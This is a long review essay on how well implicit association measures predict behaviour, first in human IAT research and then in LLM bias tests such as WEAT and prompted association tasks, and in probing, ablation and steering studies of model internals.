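Kurdi and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.10 for the standard IAT and about 0.06 for its variants. But in a later and much larger comparison, *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, Axt, Buttrick and Feng tested more than 100,000 people on 250 outcomes and found that a variant predicted best. This variant, the single-category IAT, measures associations with one group at a time.

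### What the test adds to self-report

A weak predictor can still be useful if it contains information that a questionnaire misses. Kurdi and colleagues estimated how well implicit bias and self-report each predict behaviour when the other is held constant, using a statistical model that allowed for measurement error. A difference of one standard deviation in implicit bias was associated with a difference of 0.14 standard deviations in behaviour, compared with 0.11 for self-report. However, only 20% of studies reported the reliability of their implicit measure, and 33% reported it for their self-report measure. The researchers filled in most of these values with random draws from a distribution, and they call the result tentative.

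In more recent work, self-report predicts behaviour better than implicit measures do. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,108 studies on many kinds of behaviour, found that implicit and explicit attitudes each had a small effect of their own, and that the effect of explicit attitudes was larger. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) brought supporters and critics of implicit measures together to design a study. They tested 2,114 White Americans with several indirect measures, self-report and laboratory tasks that measured discrimination. Self-report explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination, and the indirect measures explained about another 2.5%.

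These percentages are for the quantities underlying the scores, after the statistical model has removed random error. This partly explains why 45% is so much higher than earlier results for self-report would suggest. An individual's raw scores would predict less. There was some evidence that indirect measures predicted better for people with weaker self-control or less motivation to control their prejudice, as expected from the original theory.

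The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks even 2.5% is generous. In Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), he argues that psychologists assumed two kinds of attitude because the IAT correlates weakly with self-report, when noise in the test could explain the weak correlations. Axt and colleagues modeled four indirect tasks as signs of one underlying implicit attitude, but that attitude accounts for less than 1% of the variation in one task and about 6% in another. The rest of the evidence for it comes from two versions of the IAT with nearly identical procedures, so people who are good at fast sorting could do well on both, whatever their attitudes.

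The published model assumes that the two IATs share no such influence, and estimates the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes at 0.41. Schimmack's alternative model instead assumes that the IAT and one of the other tasks are equally valid, and estimates the correlation at 0.74. That is much closer to what a single attitude would produce, but the 95% confidence interval (0.56 to 0.92) still excludes a perfect correlation, so the two measures may not be interchangeable.

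Defenders of the test can also argue that measurement error weakens the observed correlation. If the test and the behavioural measure each have a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.10 implies a true correlation of 0.20. But an employer would still have only the noisy score. Kurdi and colleagues, who include two of the test's best-known advocates, advise against using a single IAT to decide whom to hire or admit.

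### Changing scores and changing behaviour

Even if the correlation is real, it cannot show, however large it is, that the association causes discrimination. Growing up in a segregated town, for example, could teach people both to associate Black faces with danger and to make a habit of avoiding Black people. The association would then predict avoidance without causing it, and removing the association would leave the habit intact.

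Experiments can partly test whether an implicit association causes behaviour. Researchers randomly assign people to a procedure that changes their implicit scores or to a neutral task, so the two groups should not otherwise differ on average. If the association causes the behaviour, the procedure should change both. Researchers then use *mediation* analysis to estimate how much of the procedure's effect on behaviour passes through the implicit score. They multiply the procedure's effect on the score by the relationship between score and behaviour within the groups.

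Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 such studies, with 87,418 participants, though the studies covered several kinds of implicit test and topics besides race. Procedures that targeted associations directly, for example by pairing Black faces with positive words, reduced implicit bias by an average of 0.23 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.10. Procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour by 0.39 but barely changed implicit scores, although only six studies tested this. In the 63 samples with enough data to test mediation, changes in implicit scores did not significantly explain changes in behaviour.

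This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reduce discrimination by changing associations, but it is weaker evidence that associations have no effect. In these experiments, implicit scores and behaviour correlated at only 0.09. If that correlation were entirely causal, reducing bias by 0.23 standard deviations should change behaviour by 0.09 × 0.23, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Allowing for a test reliability of 0.5 would double this to 0.04. Most single studies could not detect a change that small, and few people would think it large enough to justify a training course.

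Caution is also warranted because the studies randomly assigned participants to procedures, not to implicit scores, so some unmeasured change could hide mediation. A few studies told participants to fake the test, which changes the score without changing the association. The changes may also have been too brief. Only 3% of samples had more than one treatment session, and when another team followed up nine procedures that had worked immediately, little or no effect remained after a few days.

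Forscher and colleagues offer several explanations. The boldest is that an association is a "scar" left by concepts that often occur together in a person's surroundings, and that it has little influence on what the person does. If so, implicit scores could still predict behaviour, much as life expectancy helps to predict other features of a population, but reformers would do better to change the surroundings rather than the associations. They admit that this account does not explain why the links are stronger for some topics than for others, or why experiments that create new associations have found more evidence of mediation, at least for stated attitudes.

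### Small effects in a large society

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek accept that the correlations are small, but argue that small effects matter when they apply to many people at once or to the same person repeatedly. If bias lowers someone's chance of passing each of ten selection stages by 4%, their chance of passing all ten falls by about a third.

Kurdi and colleagues illustrate the argument with hiring. The United States had 5.7 million job openings in March 2017. They imagine one man and one equally qualified woman applying for each, and calculate that a correlation of 0.10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions would give men 3.36 million of the jobs and women 2.34 million.

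The arithmetic needs an assumption about how often employers choose men on average, which the correlation does not determine. A correlation of 0.10 means that employers with higher bias scores choose men somewhat more often than employers with lower scores. If a score of zero goes with even-handed hiring and the average employer is one standard deviation above zero, men would get about 55% of the jobs. If the average employer is even-handed, men would get 50% with the same correlation.

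We therefore have to test whether people with neutral scores behave neutrally, and sometimes they don't. Most people who take the race IAT show a preference for White people, but in experiments by Axt, Ebersole and Nosek, people choosing candidates for an honour society favoured Black applicants without meaning to. A small bias can do great harm when it accumulates, as Greenwald and colleagues argue, but showing that such a bias exists requires measuring how people treat different groups, as field experiments on hiring do.

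### The bias of crowds

If individual scores are unstable and predict little, an implicit test may mostly reflect a person's social environment. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) defend this idea in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*. Segregated housing and hostile news coverage, for example, keep certain associations in the minds of everyone in a city. A resident's score varies from day to day with what they have just seen, but the city's average stays much the same.

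The main evidence comes from comparisons between places. Kurdi and colleagues describe studies in which police used lethal force against Black Americans more often in US regions with higher average implicit race bias, and countries with stronger implicit gender stereotypes had larger gaps between boys' and girls' scores on a standardised test. These links tend to be stronger than those found by comparing individuals.

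Connor and Evers reply that noisy individual scores would produce the same pattern. If differences between regions made up only 2% of the variation in individual scores, the average of 1,000 residents would still measure those differences with a reliability of about 0.95, because personal quirks and random errors cancel out. We would therefore expect stable regional averages if bias were a lasting individual trait, measured badly, that was more common in some places. Payne and colleagues answer that this argument merely restates their own model.

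The two accounts do lead to different predictions about people who move. If scores mainly reflect surroundings, a person who moves to another region should gradually come to score like the new neighbours, whereas most of the old difference should remain if scores reflect a lasting trait. Comparisons between regions cannot show which account is right, and they have the usual problem that regions with different scores also differ in wealth, segregation and policing.

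### Attitudes as dispositions

The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks an attitude is a disposition, like courage. He rejects the assumption, shared by most people in this debate, that it is a mental state which a good enough test could detect. On his view, someone prejudiced against a group is disposed to feel, think and act in certain ways towards its members, and many things contribute to that disposition, including fears, beliefs, associations and a lack of self-control. A reaction-time test measures at most one or two of them.

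This view would explain why the IAT predicts behaviour weakly and why different indirect tests barely agree with each other. Two people may associate Black faces with unpleasant words equally strongly, but one may also believe racist claims while the other works hard to be fair. They would get the same score and behave very differently.

Almost any weak correlation would fit this account, including one from a test that doesn't work. A sharper prediction is that measures drawing on many parts of the disposition should do better than measures of one. Self-report may be such a measure, since a person asked how they feel about a group can draw on their beliefs, emotions and memories of how they have acted. Self-report's large advantage in Axt and colleagues' study fits Machery's view, but it also fits Schimmack's suspicion that reaction-time tests largely measure how good people are at reaction-time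 tests.

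## Association tests applied to word vectors and language models

The IAT infers associations from reaction times because psychologists cannot read them directly, but researchers can do so in language software. Before today's language models, most such software stored a *word vector* (or word embedding) for each word: a list of a few hundred numbers that a program calculates from the words that tend to appear near that word. A word such as "rose" has the same vector in every sentence, whereas an activation depends on the surrounding text.

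### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the IAT to word vectors in 2017. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. For a word w, the test takes the average cosine with a set of pleasant words, a, and subtracts the average cosine with a set of unpleasant words, b:

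s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

It then compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects. The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose that s is 0.20 for "rose", 0.10 for "daisy", 0.00 for "flea" and −0.10 for "wasp". The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.112, so d is 1.79. The maximum is 2, which occurs when all the flowers share one score and all the insects share a lower one. If all four scores were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.79. A high d means the two sets separate cleanly, even if the difference in cosines is tiny.

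Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to vectors computed from 840 billion tokens of web text and reproduced every IAT result they tried. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were (d = 1.50, compared with 1.35 in people), and European-American names more strongly than African-American names (1.41, compared with 1.17). They warn against comparing these effect sizes directly, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words rather than people.

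The vectors also contained accurate information about the world. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its American workers who were women. The WEAT cannot show whether software would use that information to treat people unfairly or not use it at all.

### From word vectors to working systems

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether systems built on more biased vectors behave in a more biased way. They computed a set of vectors, measured its WEAT score, trained a system on it and measured how much worse the system performed for one group than another. Then they made the vectors more or less biased and repeated the process. They changed the bias either by removing sentences from the training text, such as those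 that paired women with housekeeping, or by adjusting the finished vectors, for example by moving "she" closer to "analyst".

The researchers tested systems on coreference resolution in English and on hate speech detection in English and Spanish. Coreference resolution means working out whom a pronoun refers to, and a biased system may link "she" to the nurse when it refers to the farmer. A biased hate speech detector may miss more abuse aimed at women than at men.

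The researchers found no correlation between WEAT scores and bias in the tasks that held across tasks, languages and methods. The clearest link was in coreference, where WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with bias for word2vec vectors but no significant correlation for fastText vectors. In English hate speech detection, higher WEAT scores went with a larger gap between groups in the share of abuse detected when the researchers had adjusted the vectors after training, but with a smaller gap when they had edited the training text. A company that used the WEAT to check whether it had fixed its hate speech filter could therefore have made the filter worse.

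Coreference probably did best because the test sentences and the WEAT both use common career words, as the compatibility principle would suggest. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) drew the WEAT's words from the behavioural tests themselves. Correlations for coreference then rose to moderate or high, but those for hate speech stayed close to zero, possibly because a filter can recognise much abuse from slurs, so the distance between "she" and "career" may matter little. Even for coreference, a WEAT score of zero did not mean the system was fair, since a performance gap of around 0.1 remained.

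Using the same dataset to measure internal bias and behaviour can also inflate the correlation between them. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with behaviour in this setup. When the internal measure was taken from a different dataset, r² fell to 0.025. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 newer models, whose vectors change with context, and found no dependable correlation between internal and behavioural measures, even after correcting for mismatched measures and noisy data.

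### Asking a chat model for its associations

All of these tests measure numbers inside the software, which companies rarely let outsiders access in commercial chat models. Researchers therefore began to put the association test in the prompt and score the reply. A prompted test measures only output, and in that respect it is more like a questionnaire than a WEAT, although *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes word-association tests as probing a model's internal "beliefs".

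The best-known version is in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang et al., 2024). The model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group labels next to each. In one reply, GPT-4 put "girl" next to five of the seven humanities subjects and "boy" next to five of the seven sciences, and gave the other four subjects the opposite labels. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no stereotype.

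Bai and colleagues gave eight models an association test and a matching decision task, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In the decision task, a model might write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and recommend which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Each task showed significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although GPT-4 had done well on standard bias tests.

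They tested the link between the two tasks only in GPT-4, with both tasks in a single prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. If the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 might already have written "Julia" next to "wedding" when it chose who should lead the wedding workshop, and models tend to stay consistent with earlier text in their context. Giving the tasks in separate conversations would remove this influence. Bai and colleagues ran them separately in all eight models and found that larger models tended to have higher association scores but not more biased decisions.

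They also report that the prompted score predicted decisions better than vectors did. However, the vectors came from a separate OpenAI model, so the comparison does not show how well GPT-4's own activations would have predicted decisions.

### Altruism in 24 models

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk*, compared word associations, self-reports and choices using only the models' outputs. To measure associations, 24 models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" or "other-interest". The association score is the share of positive words sorted as other-interest, plus the share of negative words sorted as self-interest, minus 1. For the self-report, the models rated 15 statements about their own altruism from 1 to 7.

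The behavioural test had 17 dilemmas, such as whether to keep $100 or donate it all. Each model answered each dilemma three times. An earlier version included a balanced option, but every model chose it every time, so Andric removed it.

| Measure | Average | Range across models | Correlation with altruistic choices (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association score | 0.87 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.22 (−0.19 to 0.57) |
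| Self-report, rescaled | 77.5% | 45.2% to 92.2% | 0.36 (−0.04 to 0.66) |
| Altruistic choices | 65.6% | 47.9% to 85.4% | – |

In a pilot with eight models, association scores and choices correlated at −0.63, so models with more altruistic associations tended to behave more selfishly. In the full study the correlation was 0.22 (p = 0.29). This reversal is unsurprising with so few models in the pilot, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.92 to 0.13, and the two results are compatible.

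Even 24 models are too few to show there is no link. If the true correlation were 0.38, the average Kraus found for people's attitudes, a study of this size would get a significant result only about 45% of the time. Andric would have needed about 160 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.22.

There was also a ceiling effect. Ten of the 24 models had association scores above 0.9. Their scores differed by only 0.04, yet their rates of altruistic choice ran from 48% to 85%, the full range in the study. The test could not distinguish these models even if their associations really differed, which weakens the correlation.

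The ceiling is probably not the main reason for the low correlation, though. If both traits follow bell curves and the top 42% of models all receive the same association score, a true correlation of 0.50 would still appear as about 0.45. Among the 14 models that scored below 0.9, the correlation in Andric's published figures is about 0.25, close to the overall result.

A more basic problem is that the association test largely tests vocabulary. "Selfish" and "self-serving" practically contain the right answer, and a model can sort "altruistic" under other-interest just by knowing what the word means. Andric acknowledges that the score measures explicit associations between meanings, not unconscious attitudes. Also, the model's task in the dilemmas was to advise a friend, so its answers show what it recommends to others rather than what it does when its own interests are at stake.

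Andric's main conclusion is that models overestimate their own altruism, since their average self-report (77.5%) was about 12 points higher than their rate of altruistic choices (65.6%). But the self-report figure is a rating of 5.65 out of 7 converted to a percentage, not a prediction of how often the models would choose the altruistic option.

### Surnames and status

A more recent experiment, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), avoids several of these problems. It tested whether eight models use the fact that some Chilean surnames are concentrated among rich families. In the association task, a model saw a surname and divided 100 probability points among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. In separate prompts, the model scored fictional candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.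 The evidence about a candidate stayed the same when the surname changed.

Elite surnames scored 6 to 62 points higher than common ones on high status, so there was no ceiling effect. But the models' decisions hardly changed with the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest association gap, 62 points, yet it scored candidates with elite surnames 0.01 points lower on average than those with common surnames. For five of the eight models, the results were precise enough to rule out an effect on decisions larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

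Association and decision gaps correlated at 0.20 across the eight models, but the confidence interval ran from about −0.59 to 0.79, which makes the estimate almost useless. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07. This is better evidence against a strong link, but it shares a limitation with LaPiere's hotel study, because the association has little to predict if surnames barely affect any decision. The candidates' files also contained clear evidence of merit. Surnames might influence models more when there is little other information, though removing the explicit scoring weights did not produce a reliable advantage for elite names.

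### Decisions by simulated people

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, found a much larger gap between how models answer questions about groups and how they act. They first asked six models direct questions, such as the most likely gender of someone who evacuated before a flood, with "unknown" as an option. Each model then wrote 100 personas for each group and decided what each persona would do. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest group rates for a decision.

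When GPT-4o simulated people whom a community safety group had advised to avoid a protest, 99 of 100 Asian personas stayed away, while none of the Black or Native American personas did. Across 12 combinations of scenario and type of group, GPT-4o showed significant disparities in 11 when it simulated people but only one when it answered directly. The much older GPT-3 showed them in two when it simulated people and all 12 when it answered directly. As OpenAI's models improved, their direct answers became less biased but their simulations became more biased, so anyone who relied on the direct answers would have concluded that the problem was disappearing.

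One weakness of the simulations is that the prompt for GPT-4o to write flood-scenario personas asked how likely each person would be to evacuate, so the personas often contained a prediction of the decision. Without this request, the differences by gender and race in that scenario disappeared. A text baseline given the personas would probably have predicted many of the decisions. Stereotyped portrayal is also different from discrimination, because a model that portrays a group in a stereotyped way may still treat its members fairly, for example when judging a Black job applicant.

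### How reasoning changes the score

Many newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' word-association test to four model families, with and without reasoning. They tested 15 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
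|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT, they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, which may differ in more than reasoning. At least for Claude, a prompted association score depends on whether reasoning is on, so a score measured without reasoning may be a poor guide to a product that uses reasoning.

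Reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "restore" and pleasant words. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring out values the models learned in training, which discourage stereotypes but not associations like this one. They did not measure decisions, so the lower scores could mean that the models would treat people more fairly, or only that they had become better at giving acceptable answers to this kind of test.

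## Information a probe can read but the model may not use

People often disagree about whether a decision is biased or altruistic, so a weak correlation may result from a poor measure of behaviour. Grammar is a cleaner test case because English speakers agree that "the guests donates" is wrong, and researchers can check a model's choices on thousands of similar sentences. Probes can also read grammatical structure from activations fairly accurately, so if readable information generally guided behaviour, we would expect grammatical information to do so.

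### Grammar in 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters to test whether those whose grammar a probe can read more easily also make better grammatical choices.

They represented a sentence's grammar as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", the verb "donate" has a link to its subject, "guests". "Waiter" and "donate" are neighbours in the sentence but three links apart in the tree, because the path between them runs through "conceal" and "guests". The main probe learns a matrix B that makes distances between activations match distances in the tree:

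number of links between words i and j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations at the two words. The researchers then join the words into the tree with the smallest total distance and calculate the fraction of links that are correct. The example has six links, so a probe that recovers four of them scores 0.67. They also train a version of the probe with a more constrained matrix, and a "head word" probe that predicts which word each word depends on.

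The behavioural test was BLiMP, a benchmark of *minimal pairs*, sentences that differ in one grammatical point. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. The example's ungrammatical partner is "The guests who conceal every waiter donates", and a model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical version a higher probability. The first six words are identical, so for a model that reads from left to right, the result depends almost entirely on the verb. If the model gives "donate" a probability of 0.0004 and "donates" 0.0003, it is correct. The pair is difficult because the singular "waiter" comes just before the verb.

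Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a straight line with one data point per model:

accuracy on minimal pairs = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

| Probe | Slope (β₁) | p-value | Correlation implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.28 |
| Constrained version | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.26 |
| Head word probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.00 |

None of the three slopes is statistically significant. Even if the first is real, a model whose probe score was 10 percentage points higher would be only 1.3 points more accurate.

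However, this is fairly weak evidence against a link. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval for the main probe's correlation is about −0.07 to 0.57, which includes the average of 0.38 that Kraus found for people's attitudes. Several models also belong to the same family (five are Llama models), so the study has fewer than 32 independent data points.

The comparisons within each model are more convincing. A score for the whole tree is a general measure, while each minimal pair tests one specific point, so the compatibility principle would predict a weak correlation between them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore took four difficult sets of pairs and checked only whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, which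 is about what chance would produce. If each were right 60% of the time and their results were unrelated, they would match 52% of the time.

The researchers also compared the probe's scores on sentences from pairs a model got right with its scores on sentences from pairs the model got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher scores for the pairs they got right.

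### The exception: anaphor agreement

Probe scores significantly predicted accuracy on just one of the 13 phenomena, anaphor agreement, which requires words such as "herself" and "themselves" to match the noun they refer to, as in "The girls taught themselves" rather than "The girls taught herself". The result remained significant after correction for testing 13 phenomena, with an implied correlation of 0.54 for the main probe and 0.62 for the constrained version.

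There are several reasons to doubt this result. Nearly all the models scored above 93% on these pairs, so the correlation depends on small differences between models. The head word probe showed no significant correlation, and for subject–verb agreement, which should also depend on the tree, the main probe's slope was slightly negative. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to read similarities in word meaning, with no information about the tree. Its scores significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so a probe's scores can correlate with accuracy on a grammatical task even when the probe doesn't read the relevant grammar.

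The control does not fully explain the exception, though. When the researchers added the control's score to the regression for anaphor agreement, the main probe's slope only rose from 0.165 to 0.168. Some other difference between the models may be responsible. I would want to see the result in new models before believing it.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

One reason the link may be weak is that a probe's accuracy partly reflects what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. If "dog" is nearly always a noun, a probe that can recognise the word could memorise the label "noun" for it.

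Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task to measure this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "dog" might always have label 7 and "run" label 31. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a small neural network identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it also scored 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and only 71.2% on the random labels. Its selectivity was therefore 26.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the neural network.

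Memorisation can also distort comparisons. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Memorisation could also contribute to the differences in probe scores among the 32 models, but it is unlikely to explain them fully, because all of Agarwal and colleagues' probes were linear, which limits memorisation.

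Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to whatever shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from a model's written reasoning into another run and trained probes to predict which copies would succeed. Copies from earlier positions in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. To control for this, the paper also trained probes on labels shuffled within each position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

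### Directions that are easy to read

A probe can also read real information from a part of the activation that has little effect on the output. Training selects directions that separate the labels, whether or not later layers depend on them.

Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of simpler components called features. They ranked the features once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

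Removing features that appeared in both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's reading. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar mismatch between reading and steering, which held in 59 of 60 combinations when they varied the layer.

### Information stored more than once

A third difficulty is redundancy, which can make information look unused when it is essential. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which an activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy, and so can the rest of the network. If the model behaves as before, this shows only that it did not need the first copy.

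Jiang found this kind of redundancy in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe scored within 0.02 of the original after Jiang removed one direction. An experiment that removes a single direction may therefore not remove the concept.

### Removing a concept more thoroughly

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already developed a more thorough test in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the rest of the model and looked at how its behaviour changed.

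They tried this on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Removing many directions can damage a model no matter what those directions contain, so they also tested removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
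|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of dependency link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could easily read both parts of speech and the starts of phrases from BERT. Removing the part-of-speech information hurt BERT's performance, but removing the phrase-start information did not. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), though six properties are far too few to estimate a correlation.

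The random control matters most in the last row, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions destroys most of its ability whichever directions they are. The fall to 7.1% is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses dependency links in particular.

The phrase result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in this experiment. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%, so BERT may have made slight use of the phrase information. It may also have used phrase boundaries in layers before the one where the researchers removed them.

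Jiang used the same repeated removal and reversed several conclusions that a network did not use the information. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one, ablating one direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the small networks' accuracy above chance. Removing up to 100 directions eliminated 78% to 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. In one run, however, no linear probe could read the answer after 23 directions were removed, yet the network still solved the task. Perhaps it stored the answer in a nonlinear form, or did not need it at that layer.

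Ablation is therefore good evidence that a model depends on some information if the removal is thorough and random removals do much less harm. The result can also depend on the quality of the probe. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied directions associated with a model giving up its answer. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632, significantly better than chance, had no effect, and neither did removing one with a score of 0.710. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. A significant probe result is therefore not enough to show that the model uses a direction, though three cases are too few to establish a threshold.

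### Separate circuits for recognising and writing

The experiments described so far remove a concept and look for a change in behaviour. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether a model's next word can change while its reading of the concept stays the same.

A model might read an abusive message quoted in a harassment report and correctly predict that the next word is "removed". It has to process the abuse, but need not write any. To separate the two, Palit and colleagues traced which internal features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token. They then removed features that appeared only in the first group, only in the second, or in both. They tested four concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 50 prompts per concept. The results for two concepts in Gemma were:

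| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next tokens changed | Truthfulness score | Next tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Output only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Shared by both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the score by more than half but changed no next tokens, while removing the output-only features changed every next token but barely affected the score. Psychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation* and treat it as evidence that two abilities depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

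The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing its probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens, and most of the score depended on shared features. This overlap makes sense if a model uses some of the same information to recognise a false statement and to continue it. In Llama, the truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, so the Llama result is weak evidence.

Palit and colleagues chose the output features because they influenced the next token, so it is unsurprising that removing hundreds of them changed it. The next token is also a very narrow measure of behaviour. Recognising abuse might not affect the word "removed" but could affect whether the model condemns the message two sentences later. Even for toxicity, removing the shared features changed 38% of tokens, so the two mechanisms are far from independent.

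### Why steering can fail

Steering has the opposite weakness to ablation. Changing a model's behavior by steering along a direction does not show that the model uses that direction when it isn't being steered. If steering fails, the researcher may only have chosen a poor direction or applied it at a poor moment.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied steering for 50 concepts in four open-weight models. For a small push, they show that

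effect on the concept ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the output. Responsiveness is how easily the concept could be expressed at this point in the text. Halfway through a cake recipe, for example, refusal words such as "cannot" may be so unlikely that a push towards refusal has almost no effect. Alignment is whether the change favours words that express the concept rather than unrelated ones.

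Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total, and these varied with the text. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive directions, steering improved by 17% to 118% across the models, and detection accuracy fell by only 3%. A failed attempt to steer with an ordinary probe is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the concept.

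### Readable before causal

The same caution applies to *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which examines when in training a readable direction begins to affect the output. Xun studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers released saved copies from throughout training. Xun trained linear probes on copies from eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000 to read the correct answer on four kinds of simple task, then steered the models along each probe's direction.

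The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 by step 1,000 in every model. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, steering had no more effect than pushing in a random direction. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering pushed the model away from the right answer. It helped significantly only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. That result may well be noise, since chance would produce about two significant results in 48.

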